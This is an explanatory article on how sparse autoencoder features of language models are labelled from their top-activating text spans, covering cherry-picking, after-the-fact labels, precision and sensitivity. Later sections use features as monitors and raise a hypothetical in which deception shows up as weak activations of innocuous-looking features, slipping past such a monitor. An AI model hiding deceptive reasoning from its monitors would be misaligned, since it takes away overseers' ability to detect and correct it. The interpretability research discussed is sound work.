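# Cherry-picking when sparse autoencoder features are interpreted from their top-activating text spans

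## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how its top spans are read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into parts, called features, that a person can name. Each feature has a value, called its activation, at every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and at most tokens that value is zero. Training does not name the features, so researchers do this afterwards, usually by collecting the short stretches of text, or spans, on which a feature's activation is highest, reading ten or twenty of them, and writing down what they seem to have in common. This description is called a reading of the feature, and its short form, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", is called a label.

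Interpreting features is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal components. Much of that work depends on how features are read, because people use labelled features to monitor models, change their behaviour and trace how they arrive at an answer. A reading can fit a feature's top twenty spans well and still describe the feature badly, because those spans show only its strongest activations and because somebody chose which features and spans to show. Cherry-picking, which may be unintentional, means choosing or reporting features, spans or tests because they fit a reading. It is easier to spot if one knows how the list of spans is produced.

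### From activations to features

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, and at each token each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Most positions in that vector (roughly, neurons) do not stand for a single concept. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model often needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*).

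Sharing works if each concept is a direction in the space of activation vectors and only a few concepts are active at once. An SAE is a search for such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into $F$ feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define the two steps as follows, here in lighter notation:

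$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so each activation is either zero or positive. The vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the feature's direction, and the whole set of directions is the dictionary. Training sets these directions along with the encoder's weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the constants $c_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$. If feature 7 has activation 3, feature 1,204 has activation 0.5 and all the others are at zero, the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is $\mathbf{b} + 3\mathbf{v}_{7} + 0.5\mathbf{v}_{1204}$.

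Training minimises the sum of two costs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty that adds an amount proportional to each active feature's activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{v}_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it by making the activations tiny and the directions very long. Neither term measures meaning, so features that a person can name are a hoped-for by-product of sparse reconstruction.

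The penalty depends on the size of activations as well as their number, so it pushes every activation towards zero, including those of features that should be strongly active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their Top-K encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers set the number of active features directly and train on reconstruction error alone. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, required only an average of $k$ active features per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more than others. This $k$ is the number of active features per token and is unrelated to the $k$ in "top-k spans", which is the number of spans per feature.

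A dictionary can have anywhere from hundreds to tens of millions of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues, also at the AI company Anthropic, trained three on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each of the three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

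Dictionaries are this large because most concepts are rare. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens gets its own feature only when the dictionary has roughly a billion working features. Their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list all of them when asked. Larger dictionaries also split concepts into narrower features. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Naming features from a few spans is therefore risky, because a feature whose spans all mention San Francisco may be one of eleven, and the obvious label would then be too broad.

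### From a corpus to a list of spans

To find a feature's top spans in a corpus of 100,000 texts, a researcher first runs every text through the model and the encoder and records the feature's activation at every token. For an invented feature, the activations at the seven tokens of "We are so sorry for the delay" might be 0, 0, 0.4, 7.9, 1.2, 0, 0.

Ranking whole texts requires one number for each, and the usual choice is the maximum over the text's tokens:

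$$a(d) = \max_t f(\mathbf{x}_{d,t})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{d,t}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ of text $d$. The sentence above scores 7.9. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the reason for preferring the maximum: a feature may well activate strongly on a single token and not at all on the rest, and an average would bury that. The choice does shape the list, though. A text with one token at 7.9 outranks a text with twenty tokens at 5, and a long text has more chances of a high score than a short one, which is a good reason to cut the corpus into pieces of equal length beforehand.

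Researchers then sort the texts by score, keep the top $k$, cut out a window around the peak and colour the tokens by activation. Templeton and colleagues draw their examples from the top 20 and shade the tokens from white to orange. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, search 2 million tokens in sequences of 128, keep ten tokens on either side of the active one, and take the ten strongest examples plus five more sampled with a preference for stronger activations.

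The model computes a feature's activation from all the earlier text, but the reader sees a window of perhaps twenty tokens. Tian and colleagues found that many features fail to activate on their own examples when the examples are shortened in this way, and they had to leave those features out of their study. The text that activates such a feature may lie outside the window.

### What a feature page shows

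Few people build lists of top spans themselves. Many interpretations start from the feature pages on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research where users can search more than 50 million features and similar vectors.

One such page covers feature 1504 of an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on the input to the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The page starts with two labels written by language models, "words related to the Arabic language" and "references to the Arabic language". Below them is a list of positive and negative logits, the output tokens that the feature's direction makes more or less likely. " Arabic" has the highest value, 3.72, well above the next tokens, "Arab", " Hebrew", " Arabs" and " Persian". Hebrew and Persian fall outside both labels, so the feature might be broader than the labels suggest. The list might equally reflect only which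 words lie close to "Arabic" in the model's vocabulary, since this SAE is placed before the first layer.

The page also describes the corpus, which is 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from a collection of web text. It gives the activation density, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, as 0.014%. The corpus has about 3.1 million tokens, so if the density was measured on this corpus, the feature was active on about 440 of them. Twenty spans with one active token each would show fewer than one in twenty of those active tokens. On the page for a feature of a newer model, Gemma 3 27B, the spans come from 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each, so readers need to know which corpus was used to interpret a list of top spans.

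Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* lists the remaining parts of a page: the top activations, votes and scores for the labels, comments, and a box where visitors can type their own text and see whether the feature activates. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that introduced the site to researchers, acknowledges that maximum activating examples can mislead, and calls testing on new text, which the box allows, crucial to validating a researcher's understanding of a feature. The automatic labels don't provide an independent check on the top activations, because the language model that writes them typically works from those same activations.

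### Why people read spans anyway

Reading twenty lines takes a minute or two and doesn't require a hypothesis, as most alternatives do. For example, Gao and colleagues assembled 61 classification tasks on subjects such as sentiment and language identification, and checked whether any single feature in a dictionary could do each task. This takes little compute, but as they acknowledge, it assumes that one already knows which features to expect.

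Templeton and colleagues label one feature "transit infrastructure". It activates on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, a combination nobody would have written a test set for. Features can also reveal unexpected patterns in data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them, again taking the maximum over each document's tokens, to search the training data of the language model Tulu 3. The search revealed that the model had learned to include the phrase "I hope it is correct" in its responses to mathematics prompts in a particular format. Looking first and theorising afterwards is a sensible way to find things like this, but it becomes a problem when a paper presents the theory on the basis of those observations alone.

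### Three claims inside one label

Suppose the top ten spans of the invented feature all contain apologies, and a researcher labels the feature "apologies". That label can be read as three different claims.

- **Precision:** when the feature is active, an apology is present. As a number, precision is the share of the feature's activations on which the named concept is present. Anthropic's papers call it specificity.
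- **Sensitivity:** when an apology is present, the feature is active. The number is the share of texts containing the concept on which the feature activates.
- **Causal role:** the model uses the feature in that sense, so that changing its activation changes what the model does about apologies.

To measure either share, we need a way to tell which texts contain an apology without looking at the feature. A class is a category that someone assigns to texts independently of the feature, and its base rate is its share of all the spans from which the top $k$ came. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, an unusually clean case because the characters themselves determine the class. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data (the base rate) and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active (the precision).

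(The vocabulary varies between papers, and one variant is a trap. Gao and colleagues apply "precision" and "recall" to the explanation instead of the feature, which swaps the two. They discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" and an explanation that covers every "stop". For them the explanation has good recall and poor precision. In the terms above, the label "stop" gives the feature high precision and low sensitivity.)

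Now let 1,000 of the 100,000 invented texts contain an apology, a base rate of 1%, and compare two features, counting by text:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Apologies among the top 10 spans | 10 | 10 |
| Texts on which the feature is active | 1,000 | 400 |
| Of those, texts with an apology | 900 | 120 |
| Precision | 90% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 12% |

The rest of feature B's activations fall on rejection letters and cancellation notices with no apology in them. "Apologies" is therefore a fair label for A but a poor one for B, even though their lists of top texts look the same. Finding apologies in ten out of ten texts, against a base rate of 1%, is real evidence, but only that texts activating the feature as strongly as these ten tend to contain apologies. It doesn't show what the remaining 990 texts contain for one feature, or the remaining 390 for the other. The precision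 of the Arabic feature fell from 98% at activations above 5 to 25% where the feature was barely active.

A feature's top spans don't show its sensitivity, such as how often an apology feature activates on apologies, because they include only text that activated it. Tian and colleagues tested sensitivity by having a language model write new texts resembling a feature's examples, then counting how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, most activated on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (about 6%) did not, and 23 of those activated on a fifth or fewer. Faulty imitations do not seem to explain the failures. Human raters who did not know the source of each text judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

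The top spans reveal even less about a feature's causal role. Amplifying feature A might make the model apologise, write more formally, or do nothing, and the ten spans would be the same in each case. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge, about their own examples, that a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function, so they also relied on steering, which means setting a feature's activation by hand and watching the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels drawn from top-activating inputs with labels drawn from a feature's effect on the output. The input-based labels were generally better at predicting what activates a feature and generally worse at picking out the text a model wrote while the feature was amplified. One of their features activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but it promotes the concept of war in the output,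 as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who read only the spans would probably have called it "business".

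## Where choice enters a reading, and how a story is fitted afterwards

A feature can get a wrong label even if nobody hides anything. "Cherry-picking" is a loose term for this because it can refer to four different problems, and solving one does not solve the others.

### Four problems under one name

Selective reporting means that a researcher shows only the results that fit her interpretation. She might examine forty features and write up only the three that made sense, or read twenty spans and quote only five.

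A researcher who shows every span can still write her description after reading them, then offer the same spans as evidence for it. The spans are almost certain to fit, because she wrote the description to cover them.

Confirmation bias affects how people judge whether a span matches a label. A reader with a label in mind accepts more of the doubtful spans as matches than a reader with a different label in mind would.

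Top-k selection doesn't require human judgement. A program sorts 100,000 texts by activation, prints the ten highest and discards the other 99,990. For feature B in the apologies example, a researcher could publish every span she saw, write down her label beforehand and have strangers judge the matches, but the top ten would still give a false idea of the other 390 texts that activated the feature.

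### One list and seven decisions

The list below shows text spans for an invented feature, drawn from an invented corpus of maths help pages, forum posts and film dialogue. Bold marks the token where the activation peaks.

| | Source | Span | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maths help | so the total is 42. **Wait**, I forgot to carry, it's 52 | 9.8 |
| 2 | Maths help | which gives x = 3. **Oh**, the sign flips, so x = −3 | 9.5 |
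| 3 | Maths help | 7 times 8 is 54, **er**, 56, so the area is | 9.1 |
| 4 | Maths help | that leaves 12 cases. **Hmm**, two are the same, so 11 | 8.8 |
| 5 | Forum | it came out in May. **Actually** June, I just checked | 8.6 |
| 6 | Forum | they charge 30 a month, **sorry**, 13 | 8.3 |
| 7 | Film | Turn left here. **Wait**, right. Right! | 8.1 |
| 8 | Film | Your brother called. **Well**, your cousin. | 7.8 |
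| 9 | Forum | I'll have the blue one. **Actually**, make it green | 7.6 |
| 10 | Film | We leave at dawn. **Hmm**, no, tonight. | 7.5 |

Most people would probably call this feature "correcting a mistake". That reading depends on seven decisions, any of which a sensible person could have made differently.

The researcher made one of these choices before the list existed, when she chose which feature to open. A large dictionary has too many features to inspect one by one, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with targeted prompts: they gave the model a text about a concept and looked at the features that activated most. This is a reasonable way to search, but it also affects what the searcher expects to see. Someone who found the invented feature with a prompt about a student fixing a sum will see corrected mistakes. Someone who was looking for deception with a prompt about a witness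 changing his story will see people changing their stories, and span 8 will start to look suspicious. A prompt also leads to more than one feature. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for the names of landmarks.

The choice of corpus also affects the label. If the corpus contained only maths help pages, spans 1 to 4 would top the list, similar spans would follow, and the label would be "arithmetic mistakes". If it contained only film dialogue, the list would start with spans 7, 8 and 10, and "indecision" would be a fair description of them.

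The choice of $k$, the number of top spans read, can also affect the label. A researcher who stops at five spans has seen four corrected sums and a corrected date, so she might write "corrected figures". She would have to read further to find the spans with the wrong turning, the cousin and the green one.

How much context to show is a less obvious decision. Text that follows a token has no effect on the activation there, so in span 1 the words "I forgot to carry, it's 52" cannot have contributed to the peak, but they make the span look like a corrected mistake. If the spans are cut off at the bold token, all ten are statements followed by a small spoken word. This makes the reading less obvious but doesn't refute it, because the model may well predict a correction at that point, especially after "7 times 8 is 54". Adding earlier text might change the reading again, for instance by showing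 that somebody had just asked "are you sure?"

A paper has room for only a few spans, so the researcher then chooses which to quote. Spans 1, 2, 3 and 6 suggest corrected numbers, while spans 7 to 10 suggest people who can't decide, and the researcher could truthfully say that either set came from the top ten. Templeton and colleagues usually print about five examples, which they call representative, from a feature's top twenty, and there are 15,504 ways to choose five spans from twenty. They also link each feature to a larger random sample of its activations, so readers can check whether the printed examples are representative.

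The interpreter also chooses how abstract to make the label. "Arithmetic mistakes" is too narrow for the invented list, but "taking back something just said" covers all of it, as do "self-monitoring" and, more loosely, "honesty". As the label gets more abstract, fewer spans could contradict it, and it sounds more important. Templeton and colleagues label one real feature "treacherous turns", a term from AI safety for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough not to. The five spans they print concern a company's bait-and-switch after a takeover, platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate, a prosecutor who can go back on a promise, and a woman who might run off when things go her way. None of them mentions AI. "Treacherous turns" describes what they have in common, but so does "bait and switch", and readers would draw different conclusions if told that a language model had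 a bait-and-switch feature.

The score also depends on what counts as a match. For the label "correcting a mistake", spans 9 and 10 are doubtful, because choosing green after blue is a change of mind rather than a correction. A strict judge scores the list at eight out of ten and a lenient one at ten out of ten. Templeton and colleagues faced the same problem when they checked which concepts had their own feature, and they wrote down where they drew the line, though one could disagree with it. They decided that the description "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a Feynman feature, but would just barely count if "such as" were replaced with "especially".

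### Two labels that both fit

"Taking back something just said" fits all ten spans. So does "small words of casual speech", since the peaks are on "wait", "oh", "er", "hmm", "actually", "sorry" and "well". One label is about meaning and the other about wording, and they disagree about texts that are not on the list:

| New text | If the feature is for taking something back | If the feature is for casual speech |
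|---|---|---|
| Correction: the total in line 4 should read 52, not 42. | Active | Silent |
| Well, hello! Hmm, is that a new coat? | Silent | Active |

Rereading the ten spans can't show which label is right, because every span contains both a retraction and a casual word. Each new text contains only one of the two. If the feature activates on neither kind of text, it may need the combination, and the right label is narrower, such as "spoken self-corrections". If it activates on both kinds, each label is too narrow. A closer comparison is between "7 times 8 is 54, er" and "7 times 8 is 56, er", which contain the same casual word, though only the first has an error to retract.

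Some real features have rival labels of this sort. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell AI-written text from human writing using features of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. They then read texts that activated the features most useful for telling the two apart. They associate feature 3608 with excessive complexity, but its label on Neuronpedia is about mathematical expressions. They associate feature 4645 with assertive claims, but its Neuronpedia label is about diabetes.

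Kuznetsov and colleagues consider their own readings the broader and deeper ones. They have a point about breadth, because feature 4645 helps to detect AI-written text in several subject areas, which a feature confined to diabetes would be unlikely to do. But any other habit common in AI-written text would fit this evidence as well as "assertive claims" does. They also steered features and asked GPT-4o to describe how the output changed. This is separate evidence, but it concerns how a feature affects the output, not what activates it. A more direct test of the two labels for 4645 would compare its activation on confident sentences about football and hesitant sentences about insulin.

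### What statisticians had already described

Psychologists and statisticians have long dealt with stories fitted to data afterwards. In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr defines "hypothesizing after the results are known" as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. *The Costs of HARKing* compares this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn, paints targets around the bullet holes and claims to be a good shot. The Embassy of Good Science's *Hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing)* also counts cases where researchers leave out a hypothesis that they held beforehand and that the data contradicted.

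Kerr defined HARKing as presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had been formed before. Everyone knows that a feature's label comes after its spans, so writing one is not HARKing. It comes close when a paper states the label first and then prints the spans underneath as though they had confirmed it. Steering can provide a real test, because the label predicts an effect that might not appear. Templeton and colleagues formed their reading of the Golden Gate Bridge feature from spans alone, then set the feature to ten times its maximum activation on text where it was inactive, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

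In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe how an honest researcher's choice of test can depend on her data. They write $T(y;\phi)$ for a statistical test on data $y$, where $\phi$ stands for choices such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. If the researcher fixed $\phi$ in advance, the test means what it appears to mean. If she ran many tests and reported the best, she was fishing, which they write as $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$. They think the common situation is $T(y;\phi(y))$, in which she runs only one test but the data influenced her choices. With different data, she would have run a different test that seemed just as natural.

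One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a psychology study which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers protested that they had set out to test that one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But a difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory, and so would several ways of choosing the fertile days. A single scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and a researcher with one data set doesn't notice the others because each choice seems obvious.

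This closely resembles what happens when someone reads spans. The researcher with the ten invented spans wrote one label and tried no others. If the list had contained no sums, she would have written a different label with equal confidence. An expectation such as "this feature has to do with honesty" would have fit many different lists. So when she reports that all ten spans fit, readers should ask how many other lists she could have found a fitting label for.

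The analogy fails in other ways. Gelman and Loken's argument is about p-values, which depend on what a researcher would have done with other data, and a reading of top spans seldom comes with a p-value. Their examples are also small, noisy studies in which the pattern may be an accident. An activation is much less noisy, because the same text put through the same model and SAE gives the same value apart from rounding. Ten retractions in ten spans is very likely a real regularity, and the danger is that the researcher chooses the wrong one of several true descriptions of it. Chance still plays some part, since people can see patterns in random sentences, and anyone who searches thousands of features will find some lists that look meaningful by luck. New data are also easier to get in interpretability. Gelman and Loken point out that political scientists can't easily collect more wars or financial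 crises, whereas an interpretability researcher can write a new sentence and have its activation in seconds.

### What researchers have disclosed

Templeton and colleagues first present four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They state that they chose these "to have straightforward interpretations", because that makes automated scoring more reliable, and that the four are not representative. How much this matters depends on the claim. They wanted to show that interpretable features exist, and a hand-picked example is good evidence for that. For a claim about features in general, they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features more interpretable on average. When they describe the selection, they don't say how many features they passed over, which readers would need to know to judge how typical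 the four are.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes one of its examples as "somewhat cherry-picked". The example traces how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The paper adds that the same method, with a different comparison token, could bring up features loosely related to trivia questions or places.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report an explanation that they first believed and then dropped. They gave GPT-2 Small 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The model failed on 61. Of 24,576 features, number 17,491 best separated failures from successes, with a mean activation about 56 times higher on the failures. Its automatic labels on Neuronpedia concern cryptographic keys. In 45 of the sentences the object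 was "the keys", and the model got 42 of those wrong. Their first explanation was the obvious one, that the word "keys" activates a cryptography feature, which then disrupts the model's work.

They then tested this explanation by removing the feature. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy on the 45 sentences should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%. They also regenerated the sentences with different random seeds. In all five runs, including the original, the model failed on at least 75% of the sentences about keys, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. The model did have trouble with "the keys", but these results don't support the claim that the feature caused it.

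Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also disclose that one person interpreted the automatic labels in a single pass, and they advise anyone repeating the work to look at the top-activating examples instead of trusting the label. Their own paper shows why this is good advice. They list "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding" among the tokens that the feature promotes, and associate them with cryptography. But each of these also forms a word when it follows "key" (keystroke, keychain, keycaps, keybinding), so the feature may simply represent the word "key", which someone who hadn't seen the label might have realized sooner.

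SAE researchers parodied such readings in an April Fools' post of mock case studies. One feature supposedly activates on events that *The Simpsons* predicted, but a top example describes humanity meeting aliens in 2025, which the show had not predicted and had not happened. The writers keep the label anyway and promise to watch the news. For another feature, which activates on strings of DNA, they show more and more context until they announce that it detects Japanese variants of the brown rat.

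### Reading as a source of hypotheses

Gelman and Loken accept that researchers may look at data before they have a theory, and say they could never have formulated the most important hypotheses of their own applied work in advance. They object only when someone presents an exploratory result as a confirmed one. Where new data are easy to get, they recommend following the exploration with a second study whose methods are fixed beforehand. They cite a team that found a large, statistically significant link between political attitudes and a perceptual judgement, then repeated the experiment on a large new sample before publishing. The team estimated that the repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it did not detect one (p = 0.59).

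By this standard, "possibly taking back something just said, from the top ten spans, untested" is an acceptable label for a feature. Templeton and colleagues were similarly tentative about a feature that was active almost continuously after a variable misspelt "rihgt" in a short Python program. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it activated on those too. It did not activate on typos in English prose, so it was not a general typo feature. To see whether it covered only typos in code, they tried division by zero and invalid inputs, and it was active on both. They labelled it "code error", adding that they had not shown it to cover every kind of error and suspected that many other features represent the rest.

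## The strongest activations and all the others

A label based on a feature's top spans doesn't establish what the feature does when it is only slightly active. Templeton and colleagues examined this for their Golden Gate Bridge feature and published a graph, from which readers drew different conclusions.

### A thousand activations of one feature

All five spans that Templeton and colleagues print from this feature's top 20 name the bridge, so the top spans leave little doubt about its label. To examine lower activations, they took about 1,000 of the feature's activations from the SAE's training data. Another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, then used a rubric to grade how well each text matched the feature's description, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand.

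"Scaling Monosemanticity" found that nearly all of the strongest activations of its Golden Gate Bridge feature were on references to the bridge, and Claude 3 Opus graded them as highly consistent with the label. The grades fell as the activations got weaker, where the texts also included other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. Three more features tested in the same way also lost precision at low activations, as the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues had.

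Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations, and the right label depends on which is true. The model may use activation strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present. Weak activations would then reflect low confidence that the bridge is present, and the label can stand. The feature may instead respond most to the bridge and less to related things, in which case "San Francisco landmarks, especially the Golden Gate Bridge" would be more accurate. The weak activations may also come from the method, if the SAE failed to separate this feature from others or if its direction overlaps with theirs, so that text on another subject activates it slightly. Or the label may be a little wrong in a way that only shows at low activations. The grades can't show which explanation is right, because we would expect them to fall in every case.

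### The objection

Two weeks after the paper appeared, Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected to naming the feature after the bridge, which he compared to naming water "the drowning liquid". He accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations. But at the median activation, the text is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own grading. He estimates that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations are high enough for the label to fit.

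Aizi estimated the 10% figure by eye from the published graph, so it is rough, and it covers only one feature. His claim about the median comes from the same graph but depends less on an exact reading, because it only requires most activations to lie in the range with poor grades. Both claims also depend on the description that Claude 3 Opus graded against. Some of the weak activations would presumably have received better grades under a broader description, such as "famous bridges and San Francisco landmarks".

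Whether this matters depends on how the label is used. Aizi does not object to using such a feature to change a model's behaviour, since one can set it to a very high value, but he is concerned about using it for monitoring. Suppose an operator shuts down an AI system whenever its "code error" feature is active too often. If most of that feature's activations are on something other than code errors, the operator will get many false alarms. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also misses some real errors.

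### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues had already given two reasons not to worry much about the weak activations. They argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, so precision matters most there. They also expect very weak activations to mean little. They found that rounding activations below a threshold to zero could improve precision at the low end without substantially raising the SAE's reconstruction error.

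Some weak activations seem to be by-products of training. Gao and colleagues found evidence that their Top-K SAEs have fewer spurious activations than older ReLU SAEs, the type Templeton and colleagues used. Simple explanations built from activating sequences covered over 1.5 times as large a share of a Top-K feature's activations as of a ReLU feature's, with only slightly worse precision. A graph like the one for the bridge might therefore look better for a different SAE trained on the same model.

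But other weak activations have recognisable content. Templeton and colleagues report that their "transit infrastructure" feature activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts, which is at least a related idea. They also note that features for racism and hatred activate most on blatant examples, while weaker activations can correspond to subtler discrimination. Someone monitoring a model for bias would probably care more about the subtle cases, and would miss them if they discarded weak activations as noise.

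The claim about behaviour is plausible, since an activation of 8 adds eight times as much to the reconstruction as an activation of 1. But a larger contribution doesn't always have a larger effect on the output. For two prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared the activations of features with the effects of removing them, and found a correlation of only 0.12. This shows that activation alone is a poor measure of importance, but it doesn't refute the claim, because it compares different features rather than strong and weak activations of the same feature.

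A commenter on Aizi's post took a middle position. Removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones, the commenter wrote, but it still harms them, so the small activations must do something. Later parts of the model may combine weak activations of several features. Deception, for instance, might show up as weak activations of features with other labels, none of which would look suspicious alone. The commenter also mentioned evidence against this worry. When Templeton and colleagues set the code error feature to a large negative value, the model predicted the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there, so changing one feature was apparently enough to change the model's answer.

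Aizi replied that one could pretend the SAE ignores every activation below about half of a feature's maximum. Labels would then be more accurate, but it is unclear how much text they would still describe. In his post, he had asked what share of tokens activate at least one feature that strongly, and suggested that Anthropic plot that share for every threshold.

### Three precisions for one feature

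The commenter proposed weighting activations by their size. A hypothetical feature shows how much difference this makes. It is active on 10,000 tokens, strongly on 800 and weakly on 9,200. The concept named by its label is present on 95% of the strong activations and 20% of the weak ones.

| | Strong | Weak | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active tokens | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Tokens with the concept | 760 | 1,840 | 2,600 |
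| Mean activation | 7 | 1 | 1.48 |
| Total activation | 5,600 | 9,200 | 14,800 |
| Total activation on the concept | 5,320 | 1,840 | 7,160 |

Suppose also that the concept is present in all of the top 20 spans. The feature's precision is then 100% in the top 20, 26% over all its activations (2,600 of 10,000) and 48% when weighted by activation (7,160 of 14,800). The weighted figure is

$$P_w = \frac{\sum_t f_t\, y_t}{\sum_t f_t}$$

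where $f_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if the concept is present there and 0 if not. The last row of the table assumes that, among the strong activations and among the weak ones, tokens with and without the concept have the same mean activation.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 100% describes the text that activates the feature most strongly, so it would be the right figure for someone looking for clear examples of the concept. It gives almost no information about a typical activation, which in this case is weak and has a one-in-five chance of being on the concept.

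If someone uses the feature as an alarm that sounds whenever the feature is active, 26% of the alarms will be correct. If a threshold of 4 separates the strong activations from the weak ones, an alarm set at that threshold will be correct 95% of the time, but it will miss 1,840 of the 2,600 tokens on which the feature is active and the concept is present. Aizi described this trade-off for the code error feature. Neither figure includes texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature, which only a sensitivity test can find.

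The 48% measures how much of the feature's total contribution to the reconstruction comes where the concept is present. That is closer to what Templeton and colleagues have in mind when they stress the largest activations. But one could also argue for weighting by the square of the activation, because removing an activation moves the reconstruction by a distance proportional to that activation, and SAE training minimises squared error. If every strong activation were exactly 7 and every weak one exactly 1, squaring would raise the weighted precision to 81%. Someone who picked the weights after seeing the results could get a figure to suit almost any view of this feature, so researchers should choose the weights beforehand and report the unweighted precision as well.

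### Sampling by interval and by quantile

Researchers who look beyond the top spans have to choose which other activations to read. Templeton and colleagues divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum into equal intervals and sampled at random within each. The alternative is to sample by quantile: sort the activations by strength, divide them into groups of equal size, and take the same number from each. If there are ten groups, they are called deciles.

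For the invented feature, assume again that a value of 4 separates strong activations from weak ones, and that its maximum is 10. A researcher who wants to read 25 spans could take five from each of five groups in either way. On average she would get:

| | Equal intervals | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| The five groups | Activations of 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10 | The weakest 2,000 activations, the next 2,000, and so on |
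| Strong activations among the 25 | 15 | 2 |
| Spans with the concept | About 16 | 6 or 7 |

Three of the five intervals contain only strong activations, so 60% of the interval sample is strong, although only 8% of the feature's activations are. The quantile sample keeps the true proportion. A researcher would think the label fits about two-thirds of the time based on the interval sample, but about a quarter of the time based on the quantile sample.

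Equal intervals are still useful for seeing how the text changes as activation rises, because they provide several examples at each level. Quantiles are poor for this because the strongest activations may contribute only two or three spans. But an interval sample misleads readers who take it as representative of everything the feature does. Aizi's remedy is to print the share of activations in each interval. Readers can then calculate the overall precision. Here, 92% of the activations at 20% precision and 8% at 95% give 26%.

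The same choice arises when a language model writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a language model 40 examples per feature, each 32 tokens long, and tried several ways of choosing them. Labels written from top examples alone were often concise and specific, and described those examples accurately, but they missed the rest of the activation distribution. Labels written from random samples covered more varied text, but sometimes described the top examples less well. Labels written from samples of every decile of the distribution could be too broad to be meaningful. For example, "words in sentences about places" would fit most activations of a landmark feature, but also most other text about places. Gao and colleagues warn that labels written from random activations can be too broad as well.

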